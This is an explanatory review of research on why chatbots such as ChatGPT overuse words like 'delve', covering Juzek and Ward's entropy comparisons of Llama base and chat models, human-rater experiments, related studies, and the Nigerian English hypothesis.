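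### How Juzek and Ward found the focal words

By early 2024, people on social media and several researchers had noticed certain words spreading through scientific abstracts, but some of the lists they shared were informal. Juzek and Ward wanted a repeatable method. They counted how often each word occurred per million words in each year of abstracts from PubMed, a public database of mostly biomedical research. The data included 26.7 million abstracts and more than 5.2 billion words. About 7,300 words showed a statistically significant increase in frequency between 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and the first months of 2024.

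Many of these increases have ordinary causes, as with "omicron" and "metaverse". The two authors independently went through the words with the largest percentage increases and removed those that scientific or world events could explain. They kept any word they disagreed about and stopped when they had 50 unexplained words.

An unexplained increase in a word's frequency may not be due to a chatbot. "Mash" became ten times as frequent, probably because liver specialists renamed a disease MASH in 2023, and ChatGPT isn't known to overuse the word. So Juzek and Ward also needed a sample of ChatGPT's scientific writing. They took 10,000 random PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one in a couple of sentences. In a second request, they had it write a new abstract of about 200 words from that summary. The two steps were meant to imitate a researcher who pastes in some notes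 and asks for an abstract. ChatGPT gave no answer in a few cases, which left 9,953 AI abstracts.

The focal words are the 21 of the 50 that were also significantly more frequent in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the human originals. The list counts inflected forms separately, so it covers only 14 dictionary words, and four of its entries are forms of "delve". "Delves" rose the most in PubMed, from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. It occurs 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts.

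The list describes one chatbot at one time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote abstracts from the same summaries, "delves" fell to 23 per million, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365.

### Seven possible causes

Juzek and Ward list seven possible reasons for the overuse and expect that more than one applies. The words might be just as common in the text used for pretraining, or in the sample dialogues used for fine-tuning. The model's architecture, or one of the algorithms used to build it, such as the tokenizer, might make them more likely. A request for scientific prose might lead the model to use them. The people who rate answers during RLHF might prefer answers that contain them. The seventh category covers everything else, including settings such as the sampling temperature.

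OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so Juzek and Ward examined kinds of text it probably includes: PubMed abstracts, arXiv abstracts, a collection made up mostly of news, and Wikipedia. They report that ChatGPT uses the focal words far more often than any of these four sources. Their figures support this for most of the words, but "surpasses", "surpassing" and "realm" occur more often in arXiv abstracts than in ChatGPT's, and "boasts" occurs more often in the news collection. They also searched samples of English from different countries and found no variety in which the words were especially common. This is a weak test because most of the samples contain only about a million words, in which a word like "delve" might appear once or not at all.

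The ideal test of architecture and algorithms would be to train several models that differ in a single choice. Juzek and Ward couldn't afford that, so they looked for a model released in several variants, with probabilities that researchers can read. The closest they found was Meta's Llama 2, and they used its 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions. Llama 3 was already available, but they judged Llama 2 more similar to ChatGPT-3.5.

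### The scores and the double difference

Both models read the 10,000 human abstracts and then the AI versions. These are the published per-word entropies, with the gap between the texts added:

| | Llama 2-Base | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| AI abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |
| AI minus human | +0.017 | −0.165 |

Llama 2-Base gives the two kinds of text almost the same per-word entropy, while Llama 2-Chat gives the AI text clearly lower entropy. Juzek and Ward conclude that a difference between the models may drive the overuse of focal words. They consider the architecture and many of the algorithms unlikely to be the main causes, because both models share them, and point to fine-tuning and RLHF instead.

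No single score in the table supports that conclusion. The chat model's score is lower for ChatGPT's abstracts (0.886) than for human text (1.051), but ChatGPT's abstracts might be easier for any model to predict. *AI vs. Human* (2023) found that they had lower perplexity than human ones under SciBERT, a language model for scientific text that isn't a chatbot. A simple perplexity threshold separated the two with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94%. The chat model's 0.886 is also below the base model's 1.633 for ChatGPT's abstracts, but the chat model has lower scores than the base model on human text too.

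The double difference removes both problems. It is the gap between the texts under the chat model minus the gap under the base model:

(0.886 − 1.051) − (1.633 − 1.616) = −0.165 − 0.017 = −0.182

This works because each score can be written as a sum, a + b + c, where a depends only on the model, b only on the text, and c on the pairing of the two. Subtracting the human score from the AI score under one model removes a, and subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes b. The remaining c terms measure how much more the score fell from base to chat on AI text than on human text. The order of subtraction doesn't matter. The score fell by 0.747 on AI text and by 0.565 on human text, which again gives −0.182.

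The calculation assumes that a model's general effect is to add or subtract a fixed amount. If post-training instead multiplied every score by the same factor, some double difference would appear even with no special effect on AI text, but here it would be only −0.006. The chat model's score on human text is 65% of the base model's, and the same percentage on AI text would give 1.062. The chat model's actual score on AI text is 54% of the base model's.

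An appendix to the study repeats the comparison with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Models | Human text, base to chat | AI text, base to chat | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.616 to 1.051 | 1.633 to 0.886 | −0.182 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.862 to 1.174 | 1.928 to 1.165 | −0.075 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.854 to 1.731 | 1.838 to 1.653 | −0.062 |

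The effect has the same sign in all three models but is less than half as large in the two newer ones. Comparing those two also shows why the double difference is more useful than the raw drop. On human text, the score fell by 0.688 in Llama 3 and by only 0.123 in Llama 3.1, yet their double differences are nearly equal. The Llama 3 chat model scores the two kinds of text almost the same (1.174 and 1.165), so the effect is barely visible without the base model's scores.

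Juzek and Ward don't give margins of error. With about 10,000 abstracts of each kind, a gap of 0.165 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the base model's gap of 0.017 might be. In Llama 3.1, that gap has the opposite sign.

### What the printed formula computes

The study gives this formula for per-word entropy, with i running from 1 to n:

H = −(1/L) Σ p(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ)

It doesn't define L, n or xᵢ. The obvious reading is that the xᵢ are the tokens of the abstract and L is its length. But then the formula has an extra factor p in front of the logarithm, which surprisal lacks, and this changes the result completely:

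| Probability of the token | Surprisal (bits) | Term in the printed formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.37 | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.01 |

A term in the formula is largest when p is 1/e, or about 0.37, where it equals 0.53 bits. It approaches zero for very improbable tokens, so a text made up entirely of very unlikely words would score as highly predictable. An average of these terms per token can't exceed 0.53 bits, but the lowest score in the study is 0.886. Dividing by words instead of tokens doesn't explain the scores either. To reach 1.6, the abstracts would need at least three tokens per word, even if every token had the probability that gives the largest term, and English text usually has fewer than two.

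So the study's numbers almost certainly don't come from the formula as printed. This is a deduction from the published figures, and Juzek and Ward don't discuss it. Scores of this size could plausibly be average surprisal, which is the printed formula without the extra p. They could also be average predictive entropy, in which case the xᵢ are all the tokens in the vocabulary and the formula is missing a second sum over the positions in the text. Juzek and Ward describe higher values as more "surprised", which suggests surprisal, while the factor p suggests predictive entropy. But they cite Jurafsky and Martin for the measure, so the p may come from the textbook definition of a source's entropy rate and not reflect what their code computes. The paper doesn't settle the question, but the code they released should.

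The scores on human text are easier to explain as predictive entropy than as average surprisal. If they are average surprisals, chat training made Llama 2 much better at predicting human-written abstracts. But *BehaviorBox* reports a higher perplexity for the same chat model on a mix of web pages, academic papers, code and books, equivalent to an increase in surprisal of 0.34 nats per word. Moving from the 7B base model to the 13B one lowered surprisal by 0.12 nats per word. Juzek and Ward's drop of 0.565 would be at least three times that improvement, whether their unit is bits or nats. It would be strange if chat training had helped so much with human abstracts while making prediction worse overall. A drop in predictive entropy, however, would be expected, because chat training narrows a model's predictions. Abstracts are only one kind of text, so this is good evidence but not proof.

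If the scores are average surprisals, the double difference means that chat training improved the prediction of ChatGPT's abstracts more than that of human ones. The actual words of the text enter the score directly, so the score falls if "delves" became more probable where ChatGPT uses it. Juzek and Ward's argument depends on this reading.

If the scores are predictive entropies, the double difference means that chat training narrowed the model's predictions more on ChatGPT's abstracts than on human ones. That is still a real difference between the texts, but predictive entropy is the same whether the next word is "delves" or "examines". A focal word can affect the score only through the predictions for the words after it, so under this interpretation the table contains almost no direct evidence about focal words.

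### From AI text to focal words

Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they can't be sure the focal words, rather than some other feature of AI-generated text, caused the difference. They also note that Llama is a stand-in for ChatGPT, the subject of most of their study, because researchers can't read ChatGPT's probabilities in the way the comparison requires. Their slides for the COLING conference in January 2025 described the evidence for human feedback as "stronger, but not fully conclusive".

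The first limit is serious because the focal words are too rare to account for the result. Their rates in ChatGPT's abstracts add up to about 1,100 per million, or one word in 900. All of these rates are multiples of about 0.67, which must be the rate of a single occurrence. That implies a total of about 1.49 million words, of which about 1,640 are focal words. Since there are 9,953 abstracts, at least five in six contain no focal words.

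Focal words alone could produce a double difference of −0.182 per word only if the surprisal of each one fell by about 165 bits. Surprisal can't fall below zero, and a word with a probability of one in a million has a surprisal of only 20 bits. Even if every focal word had gone from one in a million to certain, the average would have fallen by 0.022, about an eighth of the double difference. This calculation leaves out any effect of focal words on the words that follow them, but such effects would have to be enormous to account for the rest.

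The two sets of abstracts differ in many other ways. ChatGPT uses "results" 4,075 times per million words, compared with 1,722 in PubMed as a whole. That excess is more than twice the combined rate of all 21 focal words. ChatGPT also uses "the" more often and "I" much less often. Each AI abstract was based on a summary of a couple of sentences, so it probably contains fewer of the numbers and technical details that make real abstracts hard to predict. The double difference removes any gain in predictability that both models share, but not any additional gain for the chat model.

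A general chatbot style could well have that effect. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, used double differences to study short stories written by OLMo 2 and by Zephyr, a chat model built on the base model Mistral 7B. They scored every story with a family's final model, subtracted the base model's score for the same story, and compared these differences across the training stages that produced the stories. The final OLMo 2 model scored the base model's stories 0.434 nats per token higher than the base model did. The difference was −0.121 for stories written after supervised fine-tuning and −0.567 for those written after DPO.

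Much of this familiarity was not specific to one model family. When Nik Khah and Bahreini repeated the subtraction with the other family's models, the two sets of differences correlated at 0.68 across OLMo 2's stories and 0.80 across Zephyr's. So text from an unrelated chatbot can be more predictable to a chat model than to its base model, which may also explain Llama 2-Chat's low score on ChatGPT's abstracts.

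Memorisation could also have contributed to the result. The human abstracts date from 2020, so Llama 2's pretraining data may include some of them, but the ChatGPT versions are too recent. The base model would then be better at predicting any human abstracts it had already seen. If chat training weakened that memory, the human scores would improve less than the AI scores, and the double difference would be negative even if the model's word preferences had not changed. Memorisation might also explain why the base model scores the two kinds of text almost equally, although ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly easier for SciBERT to predict. Nobody has tested this explanation on these abstracts. Human abstracts written after the models were trained would avoid the problem, as long as no chatbot helped write them.

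Juzek and Ward's second limit, that Llama is not ChatGPT, matters because chat models can differ greatly in the words and constructions they overuse. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined a Mandarin construction that commercial chatbots overuse. It appeared 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters in models offered through companies' online services, and 0.942 times in human writing. In twelve open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including base, fine-tuned and DPO versions, the rate ranged from 0 to 1.41, and ten of the twelve were below 0.5. A small open model may therefore not show the overuse that researchers are using it to explain. Juzek and Ward had the impression that ChatGPT and Llama overuse many of the same words, but they hadn't yet checked this systematically.

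### Fine-tuning or RLHF

Even if the focal words did account for the double difference, the comparison couldn't show that RLHF caused it, because Llama 2-Chat also went through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward first name both as possible contributors. They begin their next section, on an experiment with human raters, by taking the Llama result to suggest that "RLHF might contribute to lexical overrepresentation", although they haven't ruled out supervised fine-tuning. Later work has mostly described the result carefully. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which argues that RLHF is probably the main reason chatbots overuse a rhetorical figure, cites the study as support but notes that it leaves the cause open.

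In Llama 2-Chat, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are hard to separate even in principle. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's own account, supervised fine-tuning started with public instruction data and then used 27,540 examples from paid annotators. Annotators also made more than a million comparisons between pairs of answers, which Meta used to train reward models. For most of the RLHF phase, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model is fine-tuned on the chosen answers. In the last round, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

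Only the largest model (70B) generated answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models, including the 7B model that Juzek and Ward used, were trained on the answers that the reward model scored highest, so part of the 7B model's "RLHF" was imitating another model's text. If Llama 2-Chat did learn to favour certain words, that preference could have come from the annotators' examples, the reward model's scoring, or tendencies that the 70B model already had.

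The pattern also appears in Llama 3, which used DPO for preference training, so it isn't limited to PPO. But Llama 3 doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences either. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the supervised fine-tuning data consisted largely of model-written answers, each chosen by a reward model from a set of typically 10 to 30. Human preferences therefore influenced the fine-tuning examples before DPO began.

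Juzek and Ward (2025) acknowledge in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* that Llama's base and chat versions also differ in instruction tuning, tool-use training, and safety measures. They argue that human feedback is the most plausible source of word overuse because none of these other differences is known to cause it. However, few studies had tested whether supervised fine-tuning affects the use of particular words, so the lack of a known effect is weak evidence.

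At least one later result suggests the opposite. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked OLMo 3.1 32B to "Pick a word" 200 times at each stage of training. The base model never answered "serendipity". The word appeared after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 7% of answers after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Two smaller models never produced it. Comparing only the first and last models would have shown a small increase and hidden that imitation introduced the word and preference training reduced it. Choosing a word on request is, however, a very different task from writing an abstract.

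### Swapping a single word

A better test would change one focal word and leave the rest of the abstract alone. Take a human abstract that contains the phrase "the complex interplay between diet and immunity", and make a second version with "intricate" in place of "complex". Score both versions with both models, and for each model m compute

swap(m) = surprisal of the "intricate" version − surprisal of the "complex" version.

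Subtracting swap(base) from swap(chat) gives a double difference like the earlier one, except that the two texts now differ by one word. A negative result means post-training made "intricate" more probable relative to "complex" in that sentence.

Here is an invented example:

| | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "complex" | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Probability of "intricate" | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Difference in surprisal at that word (bits) | 4 | 2 |

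The double difference is −2 bits. The text before the swapped word is identical in the two versions, so its surprisal cancels. The words after it are also identical, but the swap may change their probabilities slightly, so a researcher should report their contribution separately. Total surprisal is the right score here because averaging over a 150-word abstract would reduce the effect to −0.013 bits per word, which is easy to miss. Predictive entropy wouldn't work, since it is the same for both versions at the swapped word.

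The value for a single model isn't informative, because "intricate" is a rarer word than "complex". *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaced words in test sentences with rarer ones and found that the sentences became less probable under every base model it tested. The two words should also mean nearly the same thing, because otherwise the comparison would partly measure how likely each meaning is in that context. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) found that the probabilities of two versions of a sentence are strongly correlated, but less so as the versions diverge in meaning.

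*Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) used this kind of subtraction to study word order. It scored sentences in two word orders with base and instruct versions of Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, and subtracted one log probability from the other. Testing focal words would need the same procedure and a list of synonyms.

The test would also need control swaps, in which the replacement is about as rare as a focal word but isn't one that chatbots overuse. This is because a chat model's narrower predictions affect the result by themselves. If chat training only raised the base model's probabilities to the power 1.5 and rescaled them, the 4-bit difference in the example would become 6 bits, and the double difference would be +2 bits. A negative result for focal words would be more notable because this effect pushes the result in the positive direction,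 and the control swaps would measure how large the effect is.

To separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training, the same swaps could be run on every stage of an open model. Juzek and Ward (2025) name OLMo and Falcon as good choices for future comparisons, and OLMo's developers release the intermediate versions. The changes from stage to stage add up to the total:

swap(chat) − swap(base) = [swap(SFT) − swap(base)] + [swap(chat) − swap(SFT)]

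If the first bracket is negative for focal words and the second is near zero, the example answers introduced the preference. If only the second is negative, preference training or a later stage introduced it. The reward formula also applies if each abstract is presented as the answer to a request. For a model at the optimum of a single reward stage, the second bracket then shows which version the training rewarded more.

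The swap tests whether the chat model favours "intricate" in ordinary scientific prose, using human abstracts from 2020, and in text that already reads like a chatbot's, using ChatGPT's abstracts. An effect found only in ChatGPT's abstracts would mean that the model favours the word as part of a learned style and has no general preference for it.

A researcher could also run a simpler check on the existing data by recomputing the double difference from only the ChatGPT abstracts that contain no focal word, which are at least five in six of the total, and their human originals. If the result stayed near −0.182, the focal words could not be the main cause.

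Neither check would cover every way a chatbot can come to overuse a word. A swap measures how probable the word is where a human writer used a synonym. ChatGPT may also write more sentences where the word would fit, such as openings that announce what "this study" does. Its use of "delves" could then rise even if the word were no more likely than before in any given sentence. Only word counts from text the models generate would reveal that kind of overuse.

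## Whether human feedback made chatbots overuse words such as "delve"

A chat model's low score on ChatGPT's abstracts doesn't show that human raters like the focal words, or that their ratings taught the model to write them. Researchers have collected other evidence on these claims by asking people to choose between abstracts, counting words in text the models write, and comparing models trained before and after many annotators in Nigeria lost access to the work.

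### The first rater experiment

Juzek and Ward's 2024 paper with the Llama 2 comparison also includes a small rater experiment. If human feedback caused the overuse, people should tend to prefer abstracts that contain focal words. To test this, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 rewrite short PubMed abstracts from 2020 in two versions. For one version, the prompt suggested four random focal words, and a script asked for revisions until the abstract contained at least three. For the other, the prompt banned all 21 focal words and 21 similar ones.

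More than half of the abstracts with focal words used "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward chose 15 pairs in which the abstract with focal words did this and 15 in which it did not. They added 30 control pairs in which neither abstract contained a focal word.

AI companies publish little about the people who rate their models' answers, so Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to stand in for them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person saw 20 pairs of abstracts and chose the one they preferred in each pair. Five of the pairs tested the focal words. Many people failed the attention checks or answered too fast, which left 607 ratings of the test pairs.

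Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without focal words, but the difference from the control pairs wasn't significant (p = 0.174). This tendency seems to come from the pairs with "delve" in the first sentence, where participants chose the version without focal words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). They showed no clear preference in the other pairs, choosing that version about 48% of the time (p = 0.651).

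Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had become wary of "delve". By then, the word was already known as a sign of ChatGPT's writing. A 2024 post by the investor Paul Graham saying so drew more than 17 million views, according to Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. People who distrust the word for this reason poorly represent the raters who helped train ChatGPT before the word had that reputation.

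Another weakness of the experiment is that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words can make an abstract worse, as Juzek and Ward point out. One of their abstracts, about spinal injuries, contains the sentence "These findings surpass previous knowledge", which a rater might reject without objecting to the word "surpass". The sample was also small. With 607 ratings, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the experiment would probably have missed a preference of 2 or 3 points.

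### Words that Llama's instruct model favours

In their 2025 follow-up, Juzek and Ward first looked for words that a model uses more after learning from human feedback, a term they use for both RLHF and DPO. They compared Llama 3.2-3B Base with Llama 3.2-3B Instruct by counting words in text the models wrote, without computing surprisals.

They sampled 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, dropped the shortest, and cut the remaining 9,853 in half. Each model continued every abstract from its first half. GPT-4o then removed repetitive loops and comments such as "Certainly, here is", which left 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from the instruct model. Software grouped the inflected forms of each word and labelled its part of speech. These are some of the largest increases, in occurrences per million words:

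| Word | Base | Instruct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than they appear in the real, human-written second halves of the abstracts. The list includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier studies had identified as typical of chatbots. These counts are stronger evidence that post-training changes word choice than the entropy comparison is, because they measure word use directly.

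The exact percentages are less reliable. A rate of 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in the base model's text, so one more occurrence would have roughly halved the increase. "Radar" is on the list because several abstracts were about radar and only the instruct model kept using the word. The method also picks up changes from any part of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, so it can only suggest which words human feedback may have affected.

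### A slight preference among 400 raters

To test whether people prefer these words, Juzek and Ward gave each word a score equal to its percentage increase in frequency divided by 1,000. "Nuanced" scores 8.3, for example, and "of", which became 2% more frequent, scores 0.002. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

Juzek and Ward then needed pairs of abstracts that differed in score but had similar content. GPT-4o reduced each of 50 PubMed abstracts to a list of keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 abstracts of about 100 words from each list. Because of the backlash against "delve", Juzek and Ward discarded every abstract that contained any of the 21 focal words. They paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring remaining abstracts from each list and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, and the two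 groups were nearly the same length. This method avoided the main fault of the first experiment because no prompt required particular words.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 raters through Prolific from English-speaking parts of the Global South, because technology companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Each rated 20 test pairs, plus a few that checked attention and language skills. Juzek and Ward excluded almost half of the participants, mostly for failing the attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings, or about 135 per pair.

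Raters chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test against an even split was significant (χ² = 9.4, p < 0.01), but it treats the ratings as independent, and each person rated up to 20 of the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a z value of 33.2 for whether the share differs from zero, rather than from 50%. That z value implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the share is only 1.5 standard errors above 50% (p ≈ 0.13). These raters favoured the high-scoring abstracts in these 30 pairs, but the evidence that they would do so in new pairs is weak.

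"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, went against the trend. Raters chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the experiment, and suggest that the word may have stood out to raters, as "delve" had. If so, raters now penalise words that earlier raters may have rewarded.

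In 2024, Juzek and Ward predicted that public awareness of the overused words could influence later human feedback. Current models seem to have dropped "delve". In *SlopBench* (2026), which scores models on typical chatbot phrases, the median model scored 0 for "delve" in emails, essays and chat, while the most overused markers scored 100. These scores don't show whether human feedback or some other intervention removed the word.

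Juzek and Ward conclude that the overuse is "at least partly" a product of learning from human feedback. For "delve", the argument is indirect, since no abstract in the second experiment contained the word. It holds only if earlier raters felt about "delve" as these raters felt about other words that the instruct model favours. The high-scoring abstracts could also differ from the low-scoring ones in sentence structure or other features of style. Juzek and Ward looked for such differences and saw none, but can't rule them out.

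The experiment also does not show why raters would prefer these words. People skimming unfamiliar text might take them as a sign of quality. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the preference might reflect ordinary change between generations. It might also come from the raters' regional English. To separate these explanations, other groups of raters, such as older people or people from the United States, would have to judge the same pairs.

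### From a preference to a habit

Juzek and Ward argue that training can turn a slight preference for certain words into heavy use of them. The reward formula shows how this could happen. Reward models usually assume that the log odds of a rater preferring one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' rewards. If raters prefer one answer 52.4% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer relative to the other by exp(0.096/b), where b is the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model. This factor is 2.6 if b is 0.1, and about 120 if b is 0.02. "Nuanced" became about 84 times as frequent in Llama, so a preference this small could produce such an increase only if the penalty were weak.

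A study of another chatbot habit suggests that real training may have a much smaller effect. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) investigated the phrase "rather than", which is about seven times as frequent in recent papers on language processing as it was in 2019. They used two public datasets of human ratings. After allowing for length, an answer's odds of being chosen were 37% higher in HelpSteer2 and 24% higher in HelpSteer3 if it contained the phrase. Four reward models also gave a sentence a higher score with its "rather than" clause than with a different clause of the same length. That comparison isolates the effect of a phrase much better than comparing whole abstracts, and a researcher could use it to test "delves" against "explores".

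Zamaraeva and colleagues then had Tülu 3 8B, an open model, write papers from real titles and abstracts at successive stages of its training. Out of 91 first drafts, 14 used "rather than" after supervised fine-tuning, 18 after DPO and 16 after reinforcement learning. The final model used the phrase no more often per 1,000 words than the model did after supervised fine-tuning. Yet in Tülu 3's preference data, the phrase raised an answer's odds of being chosen by 9%. Juzek and Ward measured a preference of about the same size, 10% when expressed as odds. So a preference of this size in the training data doesn't always produce overuse. The evidence is limited, because the model rarely used the phrase and wrote only one draft per paper at each stage. In addition, GPT-4o, not a person, judged the answers in Tülu 3's data. Zamaraeva and colleagues still suspect that preference training is the cause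 in commercial models, which use the phrase far more often.

Supervised fine-tuning also remains a plausible source of shared word choices. *The One-Word Census* compared open models' answers to 96 prompts with those of 105 other models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and changed little in later stages. Part of this increase comes from the model learning to answer at all.

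A different result suggests that the habit may sometimes precede post-training. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, had base and chat models write essays on topics such as remote work, and compared how often 24 features appeared in the essays and in large collections of training text. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, overused "delve into" the most, at about 178 times the rate in the comparison text. Mahapatra explains that essay prompts call for formal prose, in which such phrases are more common than in training text as a whole. Juzek and Ward's original list includes a similar cause, that a request for scientific prose leads the model to use the focal words.

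Mahapatra also found no significant difference in overall overuse between four base models and their chat versions (p > 0.25), and concluded that post-training isn't the cause of the overuse. That conclusion is too strong, because average overuse more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a test on 24 features with extremely uneven values can easily miss a real change.

Llama 3.1's base model may have picked up "delve into" from chatbot writing, since it came out in July 2024 and its pretraining text could include such writing. Ugwuanyi reports that in a large collection of online news, the phrase stayed between 1.47 and 1.69 occurrences per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023. If a base model has learned from chatbot text, comparing it with its chat version will understate how much post-training originally contributed to overuse of the phrase.

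### The Nigerian English hypothesis

A popular explanation traces chatbots' overuse of "delve" to the English of the people who helped train them. Alex Hern, a journalist at *The Guardian*, wrote in 2024 that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He argued that workers who supplied example inputs and outputs passed their own English on to the models. If so, supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate examples, would be at least part of the cause. Raters could also have contributed by preferring answers that sounded familiar.

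Evidence about how people use the word gives this idea little support. In 2024, Juzek and Ward found no sign in small samples of English from different countries that any one variety favours the focal words. Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" was most frequent in the news collection in several Asian varieties, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana weren't among the top countries. This suggests the phrase isn't distinctively Nigerian, but Nigerians could still use it more than Americans do, which was the comparison Hern made.

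*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) tested the broader idea that models acquire the style of their annotators. It used an outside event as a natural experiment. In March 2024, Scale AI's annotation platform, Remotasks, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Meta released Llama 2 before the cut-off, in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 after it, in July 2024. If Nigerian annotators worked on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.1, post-training should have moved only Llama 2 towards Nigerian English. Chooi left out Llama 3 because it appeared just a month after the cut-off.

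Chooi had the 13B Llama 2 and 8B Llama 3.1 models, each in a base and a chat version, respond to two standard sets of test prompts. The next step was to count every pair of adjacent words in their responses, in about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and in a much larger American sample. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how much two such sets of frequencies, P and Q, differ:

distance(P, Q) = √[½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)]

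Here M is the average of P and Q, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for texts with no word pairs in common. The last column, calculated from Chooi's distances, is larger when a model is closer to Nigerian English relative to American English.

| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to US English | US minus Nigerian |
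|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The two base models have the same gap. Post-training widened it by 0.0033 in Llama 2, a shift towards Nigerian English, and narrowed it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1, a shift away from it. These shifts are only relative, because both chat models are further from both kinds of English than their base models are. Llama 2 moved away from American English more than from Nigerian English. The changes are small, and Chooi gives no margins of error for them.

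The distances probably reflect the kind of text as well as the variety of English. Even the base models are closer to the Nigerian sample than to the American one, although Chooi describes their pretraining data as mostly American. A likely reason is that the Nigerian sample contains more formal or explanatory writing, which resembles answers to test prompts. Chooi acknowledges that the samples may differ in this way and couldn't find better-matched ones.

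The word pairs that contributed most to the result fit this explanation. Those linking Llama 2's chat model to Nigerian English include "of the", "should be", "such as", "it is" and "is not". Those linking Llama 3.1's chat model to American English include "do you", "i was", "and then", "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi emphasises the contractions, arguing that Nigerian speakers tend to avoid them because formal English is a mark of education. But Chooi also cites a survey in which 87% of students at a Nigerian university used contractions in their writing.

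Chooi considers whether post-training might make any model more formal, and points out that Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions. This shows that post-training doesn't always make models more formal, but Meta could have made Llama 3.1 more conversational for reasons unrelated to Nigeria. Meta also changed much else between the two models, including the fine-tuning data and the method of preference training.

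The counts for "delve" and its other forms are too small to settle the question:

| Text | Occurrences | Word pairs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 |
| US English | 22 | 7,004,385 |
| Llama 2 base | 1 | 256,597 |
| Llama 2 chat | 7 | 223,695 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 2 | 243,634 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 12 | 243,718 |

The rate of "delve" is about four times as high in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but it is based on five occurrences, which could come from very few writers. Post-training multiplied the rate by about eight in Llama 2 and by six in Llama 3.1. One more "delve" from Llama 2's base model would have cut its increase to fourfold, below Llama 3.1's. The Llama 3.1 chat model also used the word more often than the Llama 2 chat model, the opposite of what the hypothesis would suggest. The counts support an increase after post-training in both families,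 but they don't connect it to Nigerian annotators, and Chooi draws no conclusion about the cause.

The design also depends on an inference about who annotated Meta's data. Chooi considers it "highly likely" that Meta used Scale AI for post-training, and notes that Meta later bought 49% of the company. Even if Meta did use Scale AI, it doesn't follow that Nigerians annotated data for Llama 2, or that Llama 3.1 used none of the data collected before March 2024.

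Remotasks cut off Kenyan workers but not Filipino ones, which allows a further check. If annotators' English explains the shift, Llama 3.1 should have moved away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English. Chooi also proposes a cleaner experiment that would give identical base models the same supervised fine-tuning, then train each on ratings from speakers of a different variety of English.

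## Human writing and human choices scored before and after post-training

Post-training often makes human writing less predictable to a model. A chat model may therefore give a human text a higher score than its base model does, regardless of the text's content. This shift varies widely between models and is close to zero in some. Post-training also tends to make models slightly worse at predicting what people choose in psychology experiments.

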